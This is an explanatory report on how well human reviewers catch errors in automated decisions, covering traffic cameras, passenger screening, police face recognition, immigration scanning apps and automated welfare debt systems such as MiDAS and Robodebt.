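Whether the five were wrongly targeted depends on a legal question that American courts and immigration authorities have answered differently. The government regards a visa as a privilege that it can withdraw at its discretion. Young ruled that officials had set out to suppress protected speech, and in January 2026 he set aside the policy. A federal court in California held in August 2026 that the government could not revoke visas or deport people simply for protected speech. In Khalil's case, however, the Board of Immigration Appeals decided in April 2026 that Rubio's letter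 was "presumptive and sufficient evidence" that he was removable. Under that approach, an immigration judge has little room to re-examine the dossier behind such a letter, so the officials at their desks may be the last people to check the facts before a removal order.

### Photographs of drivers in Queensland

Reviewers of Queensland's traffic camera photographs have an easier question to answer. Image-recognition software flags photographs that appear to show drivers holding a phone or people not wearing a seatbelt properly. Staff at the contractor that runs the system check each flagged photograph and send possible offences to the state's revenue office, where two people review each one before the office issues a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024.

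| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage that did not go forward |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | – |
| Flags reviewed by the contractor's staff | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Possible offences reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 95% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 17% |

The software can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt offence, so these figures can include the same driver twice. Even so, people removed about 96 per cent of the software's flags before anyone received a fine.

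The software may still be well made. The audit office explains that sending many images to the contractor lets people check more of the software's work while its accuracy improves. A lenient setting like this makes sense when a person can dismiss a wrong flag by looking at a picture, but it would create much more work if each flag required a call to an employer.

If the contractor's staff were right about everything they rejected and the revenue office made no mistakes, the staff would have caught all but 23,000 of about 2,586,000 wrong flags, or about 99 per cent. One in six of the cases they passed to the revenue office would still have been wrong, because they started with so many wrong flags. Most of those flags were probably obvious. The revenue office has the harder job, since it sees only images that someone has already judged to show a possible offence.

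Assuming that the revenue office is always right is generous, because the total of 114,000 fines includes some that it later withdrew. The audit does not report how many fines were withdrawn or how many drivers successfully contested a fine in court. Some of the 23,000 cases may have ended for reasons unrelated to the photograph, such as an unreadable number plate. To find out how many fines were wrong, an auditor would need other people to re-examine a sample of them blind.

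Queensland runs weekly audits to check that the software's results agree with human assessments. These help monitor the software, but they can't reveal human mistakes if the human assessment is the standard. The auditors' list of safeguards does not specify whether the second person at the revenue office sees the first person's answer. The transport department had not yet carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy requires, and the auditors listed inadequate human involvement among the risks it should consider.

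The reviewer also can't tell from the photograph whether a passenger without a seatbelt has a medical exemption, or whether the registered owner was driving. The person who receives the fine has to raise these facts. Desk review in Queensland is therefore better at checking what the camera recorded than at checking whether the law makes an exception.

### Air passengers and the duty to check each match

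EU law goes further than most in requiring desk review. Under a 2016 directive on passenger name records, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. Software compares the data with police databases and with preset criteria, which are combinations of travel details that the authorities associate with terrorism or serious crime. Article 6 requires staff to review every match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it on for action. Article 7 bars the authorities from basing a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated processing alone.

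According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, the software matched 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11 per cent of passengers after review. Staff therefore rejected about four in five flags. The EU's Court of Justice, using the Commission's figures for 2018 and 2019, put the share of flags that proved incorrect on review higher, at no less than five in six.

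Many of these wrong flags occur because an ordinary traveller's name matches that of a wanted person. Booking data come from whoever made the reservation and often lack a date of birth that could distinguish the two. A reviewer can often resolve the question by obtaining the date of birth or passport number, either of which counts as independent evidence.

Matches against preset criteria are harder to review. Suppose the software flags a woman because she paid in cash, booked the day before and chose an indirect route. All three facts may be correct, and checking her passport number won't show whether she is smuggling drugs. The overall rejection rate combines these matches with mistaken identities, so it could hide a much weaker review of the criteria matches. It also doesn't show how many of the 1,100 people per million were of genuine interest to the police, or how many real suspects reviewers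 let go.

The Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in its 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, which required member states to give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match is justified, and to have them document their work. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria without human involvement. It reasoned that people might be unable to find out why such a system had produced a match, which could make the individual review pointless and leave the passenger without an effective remedy. The Dutch officials who received scores without reasons faced much the same problem.

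The judgment sets requirements for the review, but the Commission's figures predate it. An inspector would have to check the units' records to establish whether staff in each country now follow those requirements.

### What separates the better cases

These cases differ most clearly in whether the reviewer has a specific fact to check. In Queensland, reviewers can check whether the driver is holding a phone, and for many air passengers they can check whether two records refer to the same person. Öztürk's reviewers had to decide whether her presence "may undermine U.S. foreign policy", and no document could have proved that it would not. The Dutch staff had facts to check, but under the repayment rule, almost any discrepancy was a reason to confirm the flag.

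Independent evidence matters more when the fact is harder to see. Queensland's reviewers mostly do without it, since they look at the same photograph as the software. That works because the photograph records the offence itself and people are good at recognising a phone in someone's hand. Ruth's annual tax total was also accurate, but it didn't record what the benefit rule depended on, so studying it for longer would not have helped. A passenger's date of birth and a claimant's payslips are both independent evidence that can contradict a flag.

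The effort each answer requires also differs. In Queensland, a rejected image goes no further, while a confirmed one means more work for someone else, and the audit describes no special form for rejections. According to IPIC's manuals, its officials had to give extra explanation when they rejected a flag. The Home Office could test whether this requirement discouraged rejections by removing it for a random half of its caseworkers and comparing the results.

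Five programmes are too few to show how much each of these conditions contributes. The programmes also differ in other ways, including the size of the penalty and the political pressure on the officials. Reviewers in Queensland and the passenger units also see wrong flags often, so the prevalence effect probably helps them notice these errors.

These conditions would not have been enough to protect Öztürk either. Wilson had already identified the gap in the evidence and could have recommended against revocation, but the process had no rule that an unsupported allegation ends the case.

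## Face matches reviewed by police and immigration officers

An officer who gets a face match in the street may have only seconds to decide whether to stop someone. Unlike the officials who reviewed Öztürk's file at their desks, she can ask the person for a name or an identity document. A detective working from security footage may have months to check a match, but has nobody to ask. In both settings, officers often check a match by comparing the same two faces that the software has already compared. That can catch an obvious mistake, but it adds no independent evidence of who the person is.

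### How a face search picks its candidates

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for other photographs on file. A detective uploads a picture of an unknown suspect and gets back a list of the people who look most similar. The list may contain plausible faces even if the suspect isn't in the database.

In live face recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and the software raises an alert only when a face scores above a set threshold against someone on a watchlist. Officers then compare the two images and decide what to do, as Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on London's system.

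An officer should give less weight to a strong resemblance when it comes from a larger database. Suppose that one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool a careful observer. A watchlist of 15,000 people, about the size London's police use, would usually contain no such lookalike. The St. Louis area's collection of more than 250,000 mug shots would contain two or three, and a database of 100 million people would contain about 1,000. The software also puts the closest lookalikes at the top of its results. There are still good reasons to search a larger database, since it is more likely to include the culprit.

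Better software doesn't remove the difficulty of rejecting wrong matches. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, the wrong matches that the software still returned at its strictest setting were the ones volunteers found hardest to reject. The order of the list can also mislead reviewers. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the computer had put that print near the top.

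### Arrests that followed a face match

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler count 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has represented some of those arrested.

One case involved Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. Someone had impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" Williams, a suspect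 in the first county's case. They could easily have mistaken the software's guess for a separate identification.

Williams spent six months in jail after the detectives compared the photographs and thought the two people looked similar. None of them checked whether she could have been in Maryland.

In other cases, officers overlooked differences unrelated to the face. Michael Oliver, unlike the suspect, had tattoos covering his arms, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

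Reviewers can give detailed reasons for a match and still be wrong. A trained image examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of photographs returned by facial recognition software, and Detroit police arrested him partly because of her finding. She later testified about his facial hair, lips, cheeks and eyes. An auditor would find those reasons specific and tied to the evidence, but they all described the resemblance that had led the software to select his photograph.

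A face match can correctly identify a person who did nothing wrong. Software correctly identified Jason Vernau in footage from a Miami bank, where he had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the same day that someone else cashed a fraudulent one. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau spent three days in jail. Comparing faces could not have cleared him, but checking the time of the transaction would have. His lawyer told the Post that police never checked it.

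These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that many of the people arrested never learned that police had used the software. Someone who doesn't know about a face match is unlikely to challenge it, so the true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than 14.

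### When a witness confirms the match

Police often show the matched photograph to a witness. In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. Detectives searched for one attacker using a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, and Christopher Gatlin was among the results. Eight months after the attack, the detectives showed Feldman six photographs, although a brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack.

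Feldman put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not immediately accept it, and Feldman became unsure. One of them suggested that he picture the two men in a stocking cap. Feldman then chose Gatlin, and the detective replied "Okay!" and had Feldman sign the photograph. The identification was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had removed an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge excluded the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges.

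The detectives broke the usual rules for line-ups, but following them would not have solved the underlying problem, which is that the software chooses people who look like the culprit. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may in effect "trick" a witness by including such a person in a line-up.

Invented figures can illustrate how much a face search weakens a witness's identification. Suppose a witness would pick the real attacker from a line-up 60 per cent of the time, and would pick an innocent suspect whom police found without a face search 10 per cent of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the chance of guilt from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent. But if police found the suspect through a face search, an innocent one will look a lot like the attacker, and the witness might pick him 50 per cent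 of the time. A pick is then only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the chance of guilt from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent.

Evidence is independent of a face match if an innocent lookalike would be no more likely than anyone else to produce it. Phone records placing the suspect on the platform would qualify. A witness who knows the suspect well might also help, but only if police let that person answer freely. In Alonzo Sawyer's case, a probation officer confirmed under police pressure that he was the attacker, but later retracted the statement.

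Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups that followed a face search. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit now bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. Indiana state law has a similar rule.

### Is the match only a lead?

Police departments answer that a match is only a lead, and that officers have to build the case from other evidence. Some investigations do work that way. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used face recognition along with phone location data and social media posts, and more than 1,200 convictions followed. The written policies are often sound too. The St. Louis policy included a warning that results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision.

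The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the remaining 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

The figure counts departments, not arrests, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of arrests lacked corroboration. Nor were all of the people arrested innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of those arrested pleaded guilty. The local prosecutor said officers should be able to use common sense. Still, the count shows that a policy requiring corroboration is poor evidence that officers corroborate.

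Michigan shows one way this can happen. The state police said they rely on local investigators to corroborate the leads they supply, while the Detroit investigators relied partly on the state examiner's opinion. Each office could regard the other as the safeguard. Lack of time doesn't explain these failures, since the detectives in Gatlin's case had eight months.

### What London officers do after an alert

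London's live facial recognition system better supports the police argument. Under the Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy, officers who receive an alert must consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings might have caused it. They must not stop someone automatically, though they are generally expected to speak to the person. They should not treat an alert alone as enough to arrest, search or detain someone.

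The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces from September 2024 to September 2025, and that 962 arrests followed. The force counted ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

Officers prevented all ten wrong arrests but at most four of the ten wrong stops, and some of those four people may have walked away before an officer reached them. Even if officers rejected all four alerts, ten cases are so few that the true catch rate for stops could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent. Officers probably did better on arrests because they can ask a person they have stopped for a name and a document, which are independent evidence. However, this means an innocent person has to convince a police officer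 that the computer is wrong.

Eight of the ten people were black. The force said this imbalance was not statistically significant, given the small sample, but that depends on what share of passers-by were black. If the share was 40 per cent, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about once in 80 times. If it was half, that would occur about once in 18 times.

Other deployments had similarly few false alerts but very different numbers of arrests.

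| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Croydon, six-month pilot with fixed cameras | 470,000 | 173 | 1 |
| London rail police trial | More than 500,000 | None directly | 1 |

SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the Croydon figures, except for the false alert, which comes from OECD's *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports the rail results. A low rate of false alerts per face is little guide to precision, because precision also depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras. In South Wales, police told Computer Weekly that they had made no wrongful arrests and had seen no false alerts for several years.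 Essex Police paused live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

In February 2024, before the current policy, a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted but, like Wilson in the Öztürk case, continued despite noticing the problem. They detained and questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

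Thompson later received a settlement. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo went on to challenge the new policy, but lost in April 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says the judgment confirmed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability" were part of the design, and stresses that trained officers review every alert. But the judges were deciding whether the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras. They said explicitly that the case was not about the technology's merits, and they made no finding about how well officers review alerts.

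### Mobile Fortify

American immigration agents can use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph someone and search several government databases for the face, according to *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026). DHS launched the app in spring 2025 to "determine or verify" the identities of people its officers stop or detain, according to Wired's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. Wired cites an estimate of more than 100,000 uses and reports that records show the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. The image collections behind it hold 1.2 billion images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), although the same person can appear in them many times.

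The app's output matters most when it conflicts with a document. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* quotes a statement that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. By that account, an officer may ignore proof of US citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app identifies someone as a foreigner. This is a second-hand report of what officials said, not the text of an instruction. If officers follow it, the match is no longer just a lead. Froude notes that DHS defends other AI tools by saying that a human reviews their output, but that defence would be empty here because the officer could disregard the evidence that might show the match to be wrong.

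A conflict between the app and a document is a reason to check further, whichever the officer finds more convincing, because either could mislead. ICE could reasonably argue that a birth certificate has no photograph and might belong to someone else. The app may also match the face to the wrong person's record, or find the right record but one that is out of date, for example because the person has since become a citizen. Another photograph might expose a wrong match but not an outdated record.

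According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app, does not treat face recognition as a definitive identification and checks federally issued documents when there is a problem with a match.

Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026) lists a 404 Media report about a woman whom the app misidentified twice. In what may be the same case, an agent testified in Oregon that the app returned two different identities for two photographs of a woman in custody. At least one had to be wrong, but the agent could tell only because he had taken a second photograph. An officer who scans someone once and gets a single confident answer would not see that kind of conflict.

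Illinois sued over the app in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* describes the state's argument that agents' phones have removed the distinction between questioning, identification and enforcement. The state also objects that DHS keeps the images, including those of US citizens, for 15 years and has rolled back a 2023 directive that set department-wide requirements for face recognition. These are allegations, not court findings.

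By October, a separate lawsuit by people who observe ICE operations in Maine had raised the question of what happens to the data afterwards. Court records in that case show how ICE's information about a person can feed into CBP's border screening, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. If a wrong identification enters such a record, releasing the person at the roadside may not correct the record.

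*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE also plans to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies a face recognition app for checking immigration status. A local officer using it would be acting on federal records that her department did not create and may be unable to correct.

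## Systems that act first and leave review to appeals

In the four programmes below, software issued the debt, penalty or cut-off, and often nobody looked closely at the case unless the person appealed. By contrast, an officer who gets a false face match can speak to the person in front of her. Courts or official inquiries found serious faults in all four programmes. In each, the faults arose because the records the software used could not settle the question that mattered in law.

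### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in late 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five claimants, describes how it worked. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, the software sent the person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used paper. If someone missed the deadline, the software recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency.

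People who replied could still be found to have committed intentional fraud, because some of the multiple-choice answers led to that finding even if the person indicated that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not judge intent, which is what separates fraud from an error on a form.

The software then ended any current benefits and billed people for the overpayment, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. They had 30 days to appeal. If they did not appeal or pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency took any remaining debt from their wages.

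The agency notified one claimant, Khadija Cole, that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. She argued that it had spread her wages evenly. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't establish that she owed nothing. Still, identical earnings for 13 weeks should have made any reviewer suspicious.

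Two companies that had worked on MiDAS told the court that automatic adjudication was a "myth" because the software used no artificial intelligence. The judge replied that this missed the point, because the claimants were objecting to rigid rules, which the agency's staff also applied.

### Did Michigan's investigators help?

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined old cases in which the person had not appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

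| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher figure of 93 per cent, but that figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but the fraud penalty was unjustified.

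The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the table does not show that investigators prevented about half of the wrong findings. The agency described the second group as cases that involved contact with the claimant, and people an agency can reach may differ from those it can't.

The table also leaves out every flag that an investigator dismissed, so the 44 per cent reversal rate does not show what share of wrong flags investigators caught. That share would be about 50 per cent if they had dismissed 10,000 wrong flags in addition to upholding the 9,900 in the table, and zero if they had dismissed none.

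Court records show that human involvement could amount to little. An employee opened three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, but the findings are marked "batch", the label for an automatic step. The software had moved the cases through their final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who reviewed the file still said that an examiner had made the decisions. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step. The employees sent the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and did not resend it after she gave them her new address. She won a late appeal in 2017.

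Staff also repeated the software's errors. Partway through its review of the second group, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. In 72 per cent of those reversals, it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Even a careful investigator who followed the averaging rule would have confirmed these flags unless she obtained weekly figures from the employer.

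The comparison is therefore weak evidence that investigators helped. Even when they were involved, 44 per cent of findings were not upheld on review, which is strong evidence that they did not help enough.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The effect of such a ban depends on what the employee who reviews a flag does. In 2016 the state said that a human had reviewed every fraud flag since the previous August, while a lawyer for claimants told Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". Both statements could be true if employees were applying the old rules by hand.

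### Robodebt

Robodebt made a similar averaging error over longer periods, spreading a person's income evenly over whatever employment period the employer had reported to the tax office. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces long extracts from the official inquiry, notes that employers did not have to report that period more precisely than the financial year.

Ruth earned A$13,000 in the 13 fortnights when she worked and nothing in the 13 when she claimed benefits. Under the same simplified rule, which cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, her debt would have depended on the dates the hotel's payroll clerk entered.

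| Period the hotel reports | Income assigned to each fortnight | Benefit fortnights affected | Calculated debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 26 weeks she worked | $1,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Those weeks and the next 14 | $650 | 7 | $1,925 |
| The full year | $500 | 13 | $2,600 |

Her earnings are the same in every row, and she never owes anything. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the largest debt to $2,860.

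Under the old process, an officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt removed all three steps and left the person to disprove the tax figure online. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. The scheme covered earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's site had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

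Replying could also create a debt. The letter asked people to confirm their employer and total earnings. If Ruth had truthfully confirmed $13,000, the system would have averaged it without warning her. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The social services department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

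Outside scrutiny failed too. Glenn's 2017 investigation concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was legal. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during that investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and it cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. Glenn's case files are still useful, but his legal conclusion rested partly on what the departments chose to tell him, which shows that auditors need independent evidence as much as caseworkers do.

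### When a warrant ended food assistance

Michigan also used software to cut off food assistance. The state compared its list of recipients with police records of outstanding felony warrants and automatically disqualified anyone who matched. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that this was unlawful.

Federal law excludes people who are fleeing to avoid prosecution or custody. A warrant alone doesn't show that someone is fleeing, because they may not know about it. It also doesn't show that the police are actively looking for them, which also matters under the statute. Michigan stopped the benefit without establishing either. The court also held that the state's notices violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because they didn't explain the reason for the decision in enough detail for people to contest it.

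A desk officer who checked only the name, date of birth and warrant number would have confirmed many of these wrong flags, because the warrants could be genuine. To catch the errors, she would have needed to ask the police whether they were looking for the person, and to consider whether someone claiming food assistance from the state was really hiding from the authorities.

### Australia's automatic payment cancellations

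Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires unemployed people to attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks in return for benefits. Someone who repeatedly fails to do so can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then the benefit itself. After a cancellation, the person must wait four weeks and reapply.

An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, first considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment. This matched the law until April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may". From then on, officials had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate even when there was no reasonable excuse. It might not be appropriate if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

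The agencies did not change the software or their procedures, and the computer kept cancelling payments as soon as an official rejected an excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful. Policy staff at the employment department, DEWR, had assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment, which they said was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

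A human official therefore took part in these cases but answered only half of the legal question, and often had poor evidence on the other half as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the private companies that supervise job seekers gave Services Australia too little information to investigate missed obligations properly.

The Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. By December 2025 the government had paid 604 people about $873,000, or around $1,450 each. That is roughly four weeks' benefit, which leaves little for anyone who fell behind on rent or borrowed money because their benefit was cancelled.

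DEWR paused these cancellations in July 2024, but another 45 people lost payments automatically under a separate provision that it did not pause until September. *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 17 December 2025) stated that payment reductions and cancellations were still on hold. The department planned to have human decision-makers consider each person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and any experience of family violence, before a payment stops. An official was already involved under the old process, so the change will help only if the new decision-makers know these circumstances and can choose not to cancel.

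### Appeal as a substitute for review

Courts give some weight to a right to appeal. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two supervisors at Michigan's unemployment agency. Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, wrote that the state had offered the four remaining claimants several protections before taking away benefits, and that they had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The same court had earlier let their claim proceed because they alleged that they had lost property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. The 2023 ruling protects the supervisors from liability, but the court did not find that appeals caught the errors.

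In Michigan, most of the mistaken fraud findings were not appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, or about 7 per cent. The agency later re-examined the other 62,784, in which the person had not appealed, and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent.

When people appealed, judges upheld the agency's misrepresentation findings only 8 per cent of the time, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92 per cent were not all outright wins, since they included cases that judges modified or sent back, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Even so, the result should have prompted the agency to check the findings nobody had challenged.

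Appeals also took a long time. Michigan's backlog of unemployment appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Northern Express describes a part-time worker who needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the very end. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she had reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer had reported what she earned in each week, and the figures did not match.

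The class action over MiDAS took longer still. Claimants sued in 2015, and a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That averages less than $7,000 each before any legal costs. A filing deadline had excluded the people the state pursued earliest, those from whom it first took money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*).

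An appeal also leaves the person flagged to find the evidence. Under Robodebt, a former student might have to get five-year-old payslips from a café that had since closed. Some people did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. In Michigan, the notices did not explain why the agency believed a misstatement was intentional, so people had to answer an accusation without knowing its basis.

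Failing to respond can be a person's own fault without being evidence of fraud. Patti Cahoo, the lead claimant in the Michigan suit, admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. If 60 per cent of innocent people and 60 per cent of guilty people fail to answer a letter, a missing reply does not make the flag any more likely to be correct. An agency that treats silence as an admission is assuming that guilty people are much less likely to reply. It could test that assumption by investigating a random sample of the people who did not reply.

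Even successful appeals may not correct the rule behind the error. Several members of Australia's appeals tribunal set aside Robodebt debts because income averaging could not prove that a person had been overpaid. The department followed their directions in those cases but continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department obtained other evidence and reduced her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. That November, the government was about to settle a second case, and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging alone could not support a debt. The government then stopped relying solely on averaging.

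The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the successor tribunal publish its significant first-level social security decisions. It also recommended that Services Australia not start or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it to. That would help people who appeal, but those who don't would still lose money by default.

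### When automatic action makes sense

Software applies a rule cheaply and the same way every time. Steve Gray, a law professor who represented people accused by MiDAS, told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators with computers could in itself be a good thing. Human review adds little when the rule is simple and the agency's own records contain the exact fact the rule depends on. None of the four programmes met both conditions.

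| Programme | What the system had | What the law depended on |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | A mismatch in wages, or a missing reply | Whether the person meant to mislead the agency |
| Robodebt | Total income for a period the employer reported | Income in each fortnight |
| Michigan food assistance | An outstanding warrant | Whether the person was fleeing and police were actively looking for them |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | An official's finding that there was no reasonable excuse | Whether cancellation was the right response |

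A fixed charge for filing a tax return late is a better candidate for acting first and leaving review to appeals. Suppose the charge is $100 and the tax office's server records when each return arrives. Reviewing 100,000 charges for ten minutes each would take officers nearly 17,000 hours. If one charge in a thousand is wrong, the reviews would save 100 people $100 each. The office would do better to check a random sample, refund everyone affected by any fault it finds, and make it easy for people to report an illness or a server failure.

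Leaving review to appeals is harder to defend when a mistake can stop someone's only income. A person who loses four weeks of benefit may be evicted before a refund arrives, so even a low error rate can justify paying an officer to check the case first. Acting first also requires a rule that stays simple. Automatic cancellation in Australia complied with the law until Parliament changed a single word, and the agencies' own quality checks did not detect that the software no longer complied.

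## Bulk queries that turn a database match into a case

Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment system pursued people who had claimed money from the agency that penalised them. A bulk query covers a whole population, so it can also reach people who have claimed nothing. In 2025 American officials searched for 1.3 million foreign students in a crime database and asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million immigrants. They also sent states lists of people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) whose immigration status they could not confirm in federal databases.

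### How two files become a list of suspects

Suppose a benefits agency wants to find claimants who are in prison. It has a file of claimants, and the prison service has a file of inmates. An analyst chooses fields that appear in both, such as name, date of birth and an identity number. A program then lists all pairs of records that match on those fields, called hits. A clerk or another program filters out hits that look mistaken, and the agency acts on the rest, perhaps by suspending payments.

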